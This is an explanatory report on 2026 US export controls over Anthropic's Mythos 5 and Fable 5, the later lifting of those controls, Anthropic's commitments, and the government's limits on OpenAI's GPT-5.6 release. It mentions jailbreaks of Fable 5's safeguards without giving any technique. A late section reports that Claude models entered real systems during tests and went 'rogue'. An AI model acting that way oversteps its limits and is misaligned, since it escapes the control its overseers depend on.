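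Lutnick's letter also recorded a commitment by Anthropic, possibly made in return for the permission, to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases" for the Covered Models. Axios noted that Lutnick did not elaborate. Protocols and standards could mean technical work such as the severity scale for jailbreaks, which Anthropic was already doing and had reasons to want. "Releases" might cover only advance notice and testing, or it might give officials a say in when a model goes on sale and who can buy it. Semafor interpreted the letter as the beginning of a regulatory regime in which the government controls the release of frontier models.

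The commitment applied to the Covered Models. It is unclear from the published passages whether that term included the models' successors, or whether Lutnick made the exemption conditional on the commitment. He had little need for such a condition, because he kept the power to withdraw the exemption.

Lutnick reserved the power to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" on the models "should circumstances change". He could also change the list of approved organizations "at any time", and Axios reported no such condition on that power. A listed company that built its security work around Mythos 5 could therefore lose the model because of Anthropic's actions, the company's own actions, or a new decision by the government.

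Lutnick added that all other requirements "remain in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Anthropic still needed a license to supply Mythos 5 to foreign organizations, foreign individuals, and foreign staff at unlisted organizations.

### What Lutnick left out

The most important omission was Fable 5, which Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people; Lutnick left its license requirement in place. Wingrove and Metz took this as a sign that the government was still wary of making the technology broadly available, even with the limits Anthropic had added. People close to the talks told Semafor that the two sides were moving toward a release but had no clear timeline, and Anthropic expected to keep negotiating through the weekend. The full release came within days.

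In the meantime, a foreign employee of a listed company could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity limits, but Anthropic still needed a license to give the same person Fable 5, which has them. If the main safeguard is knowing who the user is, Commerce's approval of the employer was a defensible reason to allow the employee to use Mythos 5, but it was an equally good reason to allow Fable 5.

Lutnick also left out foreign organizations, including Glasswing's partners abroad. All the approved companies and agencies were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

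The government gave no criteria for choosing the organizations. Lutnick called them "trusted partners", and Anthropic said they "operate and defend critical infrastructure", a description that fits far more than 100 organizations in the United States. In the Reuters report carried by Hiru News, John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, complained that nobody could tell how the government had chosen the companies or why it had left out others.

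It is also unclear who drew up the list. In the spring, Anthropic proposed 111 organizations and the administration approved them, so Commerce may have worked from the company's suggestions again. If it did, an excluded hospital would not know whether to complain to Anthropic or to Lutnick.

No published account of the letter mentions an expiry date, a schedule for reviewing the list, or a way for organizations to apply for a place on it or appeal their exclusion. Without an expiry date, the listed organizations' access would not lapse automatically, but the remaining controls on everyone else could last indefinitely. Kate Koren, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the letter was "a practical interim step" but did not settle how companies could widely release updated models.

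### The organizations on Annex A

No copy of Annex A appears to be public. Information about its members comes from reporters who saw the letter, an anonymous source who spoke to Reuters, and Anthropic's brief descriptions.

Accounts seem to conflict on how many organizations the letter covered. Semafor reported more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The Reuters source also said more than 100, many of them Fortune 500 companies. The Wall Street Journal, which saw a copy of the letter, reported "dozens of companies and partners", according to GigaLaw's *Trump Administration Lifts Some Limits on Anthropic's AI Models*. Anthropic described "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Ruwitch's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic’s most advanced AI model* described a small list of American companies.

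These descriptions are less contradictory than they look. A list of slightly more than 100 could be described as "dozens", and it is small compared with the number of customers who had lost access. The Journal may have used "dozens" loosely, or its reporter may have seen the letter without the annex. "More than 100" is the better figure because it is more specific and two news organizations reported it, though neither gave an exact number.

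Annex A is a different list from the 111 organizations that the administration approved in the spring, although the totals are close. Everyone on Annex A was American, while many of the 111 were overseas.

Many of the approved companies belonged to Glasswing, the Reuters source said. Reuters's figure of about 100 members for the program seems out of date. Wingrove and Metz reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the program in early June, which fits Anthropic's count of roughly 50 initial partners and 150 later ones. A list of little more than 100 would therefore have restored Mythos 5 to about half of the partners at most. The share was probably lower, since the list also included government agencies and may have included companies new to the program.

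Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase had access to Mythos through Glasswing before the shutdown. They are obvious candidates for Annex A, but no public source confirms that any of them was on it.

Cisco's experience shows what an organization of this kind could gain from using Mythos. Its head of security, Anthony Grieco, told NPR that his team had used Mythos to scan 1.8 billion lines of code in eight weeks, a job that would otherwise have taken people and existing tools more than eight years. That work used Mythos Preview, which partners probably still had access to during the shutdown.

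In practice, Annex A worked as a list of customers the government had approved for Mythos 5. The clearest evidence is that it included government agencies, which Fortune (2026) described as federal. Federal agencies are not foreign persons, and the June 12 order had never required a license for their American staff or for the American staff of any listed company. If the annex had been meant only to relax a rule about foreigners, the government would have had little reason to list the agencies, except to cover any foreign employees they had.

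The list included federal agencies, which the reports do not name. This was also awkward for the Pentagon, which was still trying to remove Claude from its own systems. After the June 12 order, Hegseth said that ending the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was "the right move", according to the Washington Examiner.

### Five users on June 27

The day after the letter, two people with the same legal rights could have very different access to Mythos 5. The table compares five hypothetical users. The Canadian engineer and the foreign researcher both work in the United States, and neither has a green card, which would have exempted them from the order.

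| User | License needed for Mythos 5? | License needed for Fable 5? | What Anthropic supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| US engineer at a listed bank | No, and never had been | No | Mythos 5, once Anthropic had reconnected the bank |
| The engineer's Canadian colleague | No, as of June 26 | Yes | Mythos 5, at the same time as the US engineer |
| Foreign researcher at Anthropic | No, as of June 26 | Yes | Anthropic was free to restore Mythos 5 but announced no date |
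| US citizen at an unlisted hospital | No | No | Neither model |
| British government agency | Yes | Yes | Neither model |

The US engineer at the bank had lost access to Mythos 5 on June 12, even though the order did not apply to Americans. After the letter, Anthropic no longer had to separate the bank's American users from its foreign ones.

The bank might still have been waiting on June 27. Anthropic said on Friday that it was setting up access for "the approved set of providers", and by Saturday morning it had not announced that it had finished. The engineer could not use Fable 5 either, because Anthropic had taken it offline for the whole public.

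On Thursday, Anthropic would have needed a license to let the Canadian colleague send Mythos 5 even one request from a desk in New York. By Saturday it no longer did, because the letter covered foreign employees of listed organizations. If the colleague moved to an unlisted bank, Anthropic would need a license again. Anthropic might still have needed a license for a foreign consultant at the listed organization, depending on whether the consultant counted as an employee.

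The foreign researcher at Anthropic was in a similar position, but the exemption covered the company's own foreign staff directly and did not depend on Annex A. Anthropic could restore the researcher's access without setting up a customer account, and the researcher could again help study the model and improve its defenses. That work mattered if officials wanted Anthropic to fix the problem.

But the letter did not mention Fable 5, the model whose safeguards the government had wanted Anthropic to fix. If the researcher worked on the safety classifiers, using Mythos 5, the underlying model, no longer required a license, but testing Fable 5 with its classifiers apparently still did. An American colleague could run those tests, so the restriction would not have stopped the work, but it would have made little sense as a security measure.

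Axios correctly reported that export controls remained in place for every organization the administration had not approved. At an unapproved American hospital, those controls restricted only foreign staff. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out that the June 12 order did not require Anthropic to shut the models down for the general public. The June 26 letter did not add that requirement. Anthropic could legally have given Mythos 5 to a US citizen at the hospital, but it did not.

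Checking nationality would have been hard but probably not impossible for Mythos 5. Fable 5 had far too many users for Anthropic to check each one, but Mythos 5 went to about 200 organizations, and Anthropic could have asked the unlisted American ones to name a few employees who were citizens or permanent residents. It probably had a political reason not to. According to a US official, Lutnick had told Amodei on June 12 that the goal was to take the models offline. Lutnick was still deciding about Fable 5, and supplying organizations he had just left off his list would have risked antagonizing him.

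Many hospitals would not have had Mythos 5 even without the June 12 order, because Anthropic had always chosen its own partners and organizations outside Glasswing had no access before the order either. On June 9, a hospital needed only Anthropic to accept it as a partner. Now it also needed, in practice, the government's approval.

Anthropic could not legally give the British agency either model without a license, and the agency did not receive them. The exemption did not apply because the agency was a foreign organization outside the United States. Anthropic could have applied for a license under the procedure in the June 12 letter, but there is no public record that Commerce granted any. Chatham House noted that the June 12 order had cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. The June 26 letter did not restore their access.

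If the agency was Britain's AI Security Institute, the restriction was particularly counterproductive. The institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and made progress toward a universal jailbreak, so it was well placed to check whether Anthropic's changes worked. But it would have needed a license to run similar tests again. A British agency that already had Mythos Preview could presumably have kept using it.

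## The lifting of all controls on June 30 and what Anthropic promised

The legal distinction between listed and unlisted organizations lasted only four days. On Tuesday, June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 took much longer to reach anyone abroad, even though the June 12 controls no longer applied.

### The June 30 letter

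Lutnick announced the decision on X. He cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models and wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" implies that the risks had fallen. This is easy to explain for Fable 5, because Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. But Mythos 5 never had Fable 5's cybersecurity limits, and on Friday Lutnick had still required a license for every foreign organization that wanted it. It is unclear what changed over the weekend.

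Lutnick also wrote to Anthropic. Reuters saw the letter, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, relayed three things that the company had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report any malicious activity to the government

Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

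This went further than the June 26 letter in two ways. The earlier letter recorded a promise to cooperate on the "Covered Models", without making clear whether that included their successors. The new one explicitly mentioned future models, which gave the government a say over products Anthropic had not yet built. Lutnick had also reserved the power to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed, and he now added Anthropic's own conduct as a reason.

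The promise to report "any malicious activity" is hard to take literally. A service with hundreds of millions of users presumably sees attempted fraud and hacking every day, and officials would receive more reports than they could handle. The two sides may have agreed on a threshold for reporting, but the reported terms do not include one.

Lutnick could quickly reimpose the controls with a second is-informed letter, but the legal basis might be even weaker than in June. The military-intelligence rule depends on a risk of diversion, and a company can break a promise to cooperate without increasing that risk.

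The administration was still worried about such models. Sobhan noted that on the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons.

### The four commitments

On June 30, Anthropic published four commitments that it said reflected both existing work and new proposals, but it did not clearly separate the two. It had been working with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years, and had spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind the June 2 executive order.

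Under the commitment on early access, designated government partners can test new models and their safeguards before a broad release. Much of this already existed under the executive order, which had set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to offer models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Anthropic added "expanded" access and technical staff to work alongside the government's testers. The commitment applies only to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic did not say who decides which models qualify. It also did not promise to hold back a release if the testers objected, although the two sides had fought on June 12 over a demand to withdraw a model.

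Anthropic also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the resulting safeguards for independent testing. It would show officials its threat-intelligence reports before publishing them and join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the executive order had established. These last two commitments appear to be new, as does a team that Anthropic said it was creating to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

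The word "significant" leaves a large gap in the promise. Read literally, the promise would not have required Anthropic to tell the government about the jailbreak that led to the shutdown, because Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor. The severity scale Anthropic was drafting could narrow this gap, but only if officials accepted the scores.

The offer of staff and computing power for joint research looks like the newest of the four. Anthropic said it would set up dedicated teams to work on shared government priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The computing power could help a lot because thorough testing means running a large model many thousands of times. But Anthropic gave no headcount, amount of computing or start date, so outsiders cannot check whether it kept the promise. Testers who rely on a company's computers and engineers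 may find it harder to judge that company's products independently.

Finally, Anthropic promised to work toward a voluntary, industry-wide standard for security and evaluation, and to contribute tests and tools. Work on one part, the severity scale, had already begun. Anthropic could keep this promise even if other developers never adopted a standard, because it promised only to work toward one. It also said that the rules should eventually become law and apply equally to all frontier developers.

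Anthropic's text provides no way to enforce these promises and sets no deadlines or penalties. Lutnick's letter only partly makes up for this. Its terms, as reported by Reuters, overlap with the promises on early testing, information sharing and perhaps the industry standard, so failing to keep those promises could bring the controls back. The reported terms do not mention research staff or computing power.

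Commercial pressure may matter more than either document. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce" and pointed out that open hostility with the administration, or the risk of the government turning off Anthropic's models again, could hinder the company's planned share sale.

### Why Mythos 5 came back more slowly

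Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own platforms on July 1, and customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services got it back soon afterward, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic also announced on July 1 that access to both models was restored, but only "a set of US organizations" had regained Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to the other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

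The June 12 order no longer explained the delay, because Anthropic could now send Mythos 5 to a German power company without applying for a license. Anthropic had its own reasons for caution, since choosing who can use Mythos 5 is one of the main safeguards on the model. It had also just agreed to cooperate with the secretary on protocols for the model, and he could reimpose the controls if he was dissatisfied. The government seems to have kept a say over who could join Glasswing. Seven weeks later, Anthropic wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it was still expanding the program "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government".

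Chatham House presumed on July 2 that the European Union would regain the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered it in early June. Ten weeks later, on September 10, EU spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) noted that the agency still had no access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1.

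It is unclear when, or whether, most foreign Glasswing partners regained access to Mythos 5. South Korea's internet security agency and Samsung Electronics were among the Korean organizations that received access in early June, according to The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026), but there is no clear date for the return of access to either.

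In Japan, ministers dealt with the question of access. A transcript published by Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026) shows that on June 24 its minister cited recent discussions with Bessent about Mythos while describing AI security tools for the country's three largest banks.

Some Glasswing organizations kept access to the older Mythos Preview during the June shutdown, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

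On August 21 Anthropic also began letting companies on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 to scan their code through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. Customers can't send Mythos 5 their own requests, so they have much less opportunity to steer it toward writing an exploit. Anthropic limits the scans to code the customer owns, which matters because a list of flaws would still help an attacker who had someone else's code. The announcement did not restrict the service to American companies, so foreign ones could apparently use it too.

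### Applying for Mythos 5.2

On June 9, before the government intervened, Anthropic was already working on a standard program to give vetted users Mythos 5, though it had no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The June order therefore doesn't fully explain the application process that opened on October 6, described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

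When Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, Anthropic invited organizations to apply through that program or a similar one for the life sciences (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). All three tiers of the cybersecurity program include the model. The table uses the rules in Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
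|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Authorized mock break-ins, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
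| US government role in review | None stated | None stated | Reviews every application with Anthropic |

*Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) described Mythos 5.2 as limited to authorized organizations, but according to the guide, independent researchers and bug hunters can also apply for Defense Access. Individuals have to show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a selfie. Organizations provide their legal name, address and registration number, and must confirm that they have certain security controls, such as multi-factor authentication.

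The guide does not require US citizenship or an American address. It accepts national identity cards, which the United States does not issue to its citizens, so Anthropic evidently expects foreign applicants. In June, by contrast, users needed a license because they held foreign passports.

Applicants also know much more than organizations did in June, when nobody published criteria for Annex A or a way to get onto it. An organization that Anthropic rejects can now keep any lower tier it qualified for and reapply after seven days. Specialized Access, the tier meant for existing Glasswing members, is the least transparent part because Anthropic does not say whether officials can veto an application or only advise on it.

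### The reserved powers and the models' conduct in tests

It is hard to tell whether Lutnick has used the powers he reserved on June 30. Anthropic has since released two successors to Fable 5 for sale to the public, which would have been very difficult under a license requirement like the one in June. In September Lutnick said the company had done what the government asked. But is-informed letters are private, and the first one became known because two models disappeared overnight. A narrower order, such as one about a single foreign partner, might never become public.

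Since June, Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models entered real systems during tests, and Gangwar has written that the Fable and Mythos models had a history of "going rogue in testing".

In June, officials feared that a customer would get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the model in an attack. Classifiers and identity checks are meant to prevent that kind of misuse, but they are not designed to control what a model does on its own during a test. Anthropic's promise to notify the government about jailbreaks and misuse does not clearly cover that behavior either, but Lutnick's condition that the company detect and address security risks is broad enough to include it.

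## How government clearance of new models took shape

Lutnick's letters applied only to Anthropic. An executive order that Trump signed on June 2, ten days before Commerce restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, covered the whole industry. It called for a voluntary government testing process, which officials had until August to design. That process was still unfinished at the end of June. By then, the government had placed limits on access to two companies' models and worked out the terms with each company separately.

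### The June 2 order

In May Trump nearly signed a version that, according to The Washington Times (2026), invited AI companies to give the government early access to new models for 90 days. Several companies planned to send executives to a signing event on May 21, but Trump canceled it because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China and everyone else, PBS reported. The version he signed in June, without a ceremony, cut the testing period to 30 days.

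The order Trump signed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies to "covered frontier models". He told agencies to develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model counts as covered, rather than defining the term by size, cost or computing power. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered after consulting officials such as the national cyber director and the head of CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks. Read literally, the definition excludes a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The term is unrelated to "Covered Models" in Lutnick's June 26 letter, which meant only Anthropic's two restricted models.

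Trump asked for a voluntary framework under which developers could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to improve security

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public launch. Trump set no length for the partner stage, so a model could spend a month with government testers and then several more months with banks and power companies before anyone else could buy it.

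Trump assigned the design of all this to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, the testing office inside NIST. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI a month before the order. But Commerce had a power that the other agencies lacked, and by mid-June it was deciding who could use Anthropic's models.

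Officials also disagreed about who should review new models and how much the public should see. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause may help explain why Anthropic's paraphrase is the only public account of CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards.

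### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators taking part voluntarily. The clearinghouse was meant to coordinate the search for flaws, verify reported ones, decide which to fix first and distribute patches. Glasswing's partners had already fallen behind on the later of these steps.

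The clearinghouse has no authority over releases, but it shows that Trump wanted the strongest models made available to defenders as well as reviewed. In the same order, he told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Few of these organizations are likely to have been on a list like Annex A.

The Next Web reported that the White House later launched Gold Eagle, a project that coordinates AI-powered cyber defense and finds vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse has a similar job, so the two are probably the same project or parts of one effort.

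### The clause on licensing

Trump wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a new AI model. Companies and officials have cited that sentence ever since.

The clause stops officials from using that section as authority for a mandatory licensing system, but it does not stop them from using another law. Trump also preserved any authority that agencies already had by statute. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that the clause does not address export controls, and that a model designated as covered would be a strong candidate for them.

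The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. A developer that thought the government had made the voluntary process compulsory would have to sue under a different law, as Legion did over the June 12 order.

### The Mythos threshold

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models seven weeks before the voluntary framework was due. Around the same time, an administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration, so it could make sure the government's national security systems were hardened enough.

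The requirement the official described went well beyond Trump's order, which had let developers choose whether to submit a model. The order also called for a tested threshold, but the official's threshold was Anthropic's Mythos 5. A developer without access to Mythos 5 would have had trouble judging whether its own model was as strong.

If release depends on the government's own defenses, as the official's reason for the requirement suggests, a developer can't earn it by building better safeguards and has to wait for agencies to patch their systems. This was one unnamed official's description, not a written rule, but officials applied something like it to the next model they considered comparable, which was from OpenAI.

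### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before releasing it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The previews began before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment did not prompt OpenAI to start cooperating.

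The White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On Wednesday, June 24, Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

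OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve individual customers or that the launch would start with only about 20. Altman posted on X that the limited preview was "bad news" and had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

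OpenAI's preview opened on June 26, the day Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its approved list. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was limiting access at the government's request because it believed this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It called the limit a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on the executive order's framework and "a repeatable process for future model releases".

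OpenAI said it did not want a government process for granting access to become "the long-term default", because this kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Altman wrote in a memo to employees that the company had also told the government this.

#### Who approved the customers

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the customer list. OpenAI's post described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI told officials who they were. But Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information cited in McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

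*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. This fits both versions. If officials had no objections, the feedback was a formality, but if they objected to a name, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to defy them. Altman's description to his staff suggests that he did not expect to defy them.

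#### Whether GPT-5.6 was at the Mythos level

OpenAI's tests partly support the "Mythos-like" label. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a benchmark of exploitation skills. It found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit in the code of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and that it fell short of the "critical" level on the company's risk scale.

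The government therefore seems to have acted at a lower level of danger than OpenAI's most serious category, which is reasonable if officials wanted to intervene before a model could do the worst things. However, the comparison was with Mythos Preview, the April model, while the June 12 order covered the stronger Mythos 5. Without a published threshold, nobody outside the process could tell whether the official meant Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 by "Mythos level".

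The limits also covered the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with that of GPT-5.5, which was already on the market. Holding Terra back is hard to justify on that description alone, but OpenAI also reported that all three models became much better at hacking when they had more time to reason. Officials may have worried about that improvement, or they may simply have asked OpenAI to hold back the whole series.

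#### The end of the preview

CAISI did more testing after June 26, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that all three models would launch publicly on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had approved the launch.

The White House rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the licensing clause in the June 2 order.

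This is probably right as a matter of law. No public order required OpenAI to limit the preview, and it could apparently have launched on June 26 without breaking any rule. But OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. If Axios' source is accurate, Altman and Lutnick had discussed approval rather than advice. OpenAI had also just seen the government ask Anthropic to take its models down and, within hours, impose a license requirement when Anthropic did not.

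### The two cases compared

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic through a legal order, while the White House relied only on OpenAI's agreement. The two restrictions still lasted about the same length of time.

| | Anthropic: Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Is-informed letter under export-control law, with criminal and civil penalties | A request from two White House offices |
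| Trigger | Amazon's jailbreak report, after the release | "Mythos-like" capability, before the release |
| Who chose the partners | Commerce approved the names in Annex A, but who proposed them is unclear | OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback |
| Duration | 18 days of controls, from June 12 to June 30 | 13 days, from the June 26 preview to the planned launch on July 9 |
| What ended it | Lutnick withdrew the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards and made commitments | OpenAI announced the launch after more CAISI testing and meetings with officials |

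Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already using, while OpenAI's customers kept the models they had and waited two weeks longer for a better one. This difference is a strong practical argument for testing models before release, whatever one thinks of how the government did it.

OpenAI's experience also resembles the sequence in the executive order. The government saw GPT-5.6 for about a month, then a small group of partners got it, and then the public did. The main difference is that the government asked OpenAI in June to include the partner stage, while the order left that stage to the developer, who could work with officials to choose partners.

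### The August framework

The agencies' 60 days ended on Saturday, August 1, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The following Monday, a White House official said that the framework had been "complete by the deadline" but would not say what it contained or when companies would begin using it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Commerce had restricted Anthropic, but the company had been discussing a formal process for reviewing models before release since at least June, and so helped shape the rules that followed.

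On August 4 officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Companies the White House had not invited did not learn what was in the framework.

The administration decided not to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. Trump's order had required secrecy only for the tests of hacking ability. A White House official acknowledged that the framework wasn't classified, but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

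Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios, in another *Scoop* (2026), that a covered frontier model is a closed model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. A closed model is one whose developer does not release the weights. According to these accounts, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

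The framework differs from the June order in two ways. Its term "national security risks" could include biological weapons, which the order left out by focusing on hacking. The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release, while the order made no exception for them.

That exclusion has a practical basis, since no agency can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. But for the same reason, testing before release would be most valuable for these models, because officials get only one chance to object. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the administration told companies at the August 4 meeting it was considering adding open-weight models.

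The most capable open models mostly come from China, and a voluntary American process was never likely to include them. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the process depends on companies that want to stay in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

#### How a review works

Officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testers learn more from a nearly finished model because its safeguards are part of what they need to check. But a serious problem found at that stage is expensive to fix, and the company may already have announced a release date.

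Officials from several offices take part in each review. The models are kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Careless storage would create a serious new risk of a foreign government stealing the weights.

Sources also told Axios that during the 30 days "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff might lose some access to their model during the review. If so, the framework would cover companies' internal use of unreleased models, which earlier proposals mostly neglected. It would also be a heavy burden on developers, because their engineers normally keep testing and improving a model until its launch. The phrase could instead refer to government employees, which would fit the June order better, because Trump asked for protection against insider risks when the government has access to a model.

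Unless officials have changed the framework since August, a developer with a powerful closed model in December 2026 can expect a process like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether the model is covered. It may get an answer without seeing the tests behind it, because officials share the classified assessments only "as appropriate".
2. If the model is covered, the developer can offer the government a nearly finished version for up to 30 days.
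3. The developer and officials choose trusted partners for early access. The criteria are unknown, and so is whether foreign governments can qualify.
4. The developer decides when to release the model more widely.

The order gives officials no power to extend the 30 days or to stop the release if they dislike what they find. A developer could also skip the review. But Commerce could still send the developer an is-informed letter on launch day, so skipping the review is risky even if the legal theory behind such a letter is as weak as many lawyers think.

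### Releases after July

OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on September 3. According to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026), the company said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. If that claim was right, GPT-6 Astra would easily have met the threshold the official described in June. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

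These launches reveal little about how clearance now works. Under a private framework, a company can submit a model, change it in response to officials' concerns and release it without disclosing the review or the changes. Developers also stagger releases for their own reasons, so a phased rollout is not evidence of government pressure. Anthropic, for example, made its own decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public in April. The public knew about the government's role in GPT-5.6 mainly because OpenAI disclosed it and complained.

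Developers can also stop a release themselves. In late September, OpenAI pulled a new model after widespread security worries, a decision likely to delay GPT-6.1, according to Hale's (2026) *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

The government's role is clearer in approving individual customers. Anthropic says US officials review every application for Specialized Access, the most permissive tier of its cybersecurity program. This review is much closer to the June lists than to the order's 30-day test, and it continues after the model's release.

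CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on September 10. By then, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, a coalition of groups from the left and right had called for its publication. The White House had still not released it in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic questions that remained unsettled, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

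### Proposals to change the process

Some members of Congress want to replace the private framework with a public one. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would move oversight of frontier models to a civilian-led federal system, Nolan reported. Under the June order, the NSA, a military intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. A civilian agency could more easily publish its criteria, but it would probably still need the NSA's help to test models' hacking skills.

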